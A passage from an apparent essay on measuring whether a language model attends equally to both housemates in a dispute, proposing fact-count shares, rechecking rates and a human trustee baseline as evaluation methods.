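They could count the important facts that the model asks about or uses for each housemate. Suppose that when the violinist writes, the model examines four facts about her practice and one about his sleep, and that when the laundry worker writes, it examines four about his sleep and one about her practice. Across the two conversations, each interest receives the same attention, five facts. But within each conversation, the absent housemate gets only a fifth of it:

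absent party's share = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

If the two claims are about equally complicated, equal care would make this share close to half. The examiners should therefore compare the housemates within each conversation as well as across the swap. They should also check the total against the minimum, because even one fact about each housemate would give a share of exactly half.

How often a model rechecks its answer would be a poor measure of equal care. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found rechecking in 46 per cent of the written reasoning they analysed. When one model rechecked its view of a dilemma, the others usually did too, so the difficulty of the dilemma seems to have prompted it. Models gave less stable verdicts on dilemmas with more rechecking, and one model went back and forth at length without settling on anything. Rechecking would be informative if a model did it more for one housemate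 than for the other in the same quarrel.

The trustee's standard can be used to set the minimum. Researchers could ask ordinary people who work nights, or who have to practise an instrument, to plan three weeks in a shared house for themselves. They would record which facts these people checked and how many alternatives they tried before giving up part of what they wanted. The model would then judge the same situations for others. If it checked as much for each housemate as people check for themselves, and kept doing so when the user was impatient or its instructions told it to please the user, it would show the care Rawls described, even without interests of its own for comparison. A model that stopped sooner, always at the first arrangement that sounded fair, would fall short even if it treated both housemates exactly alike.
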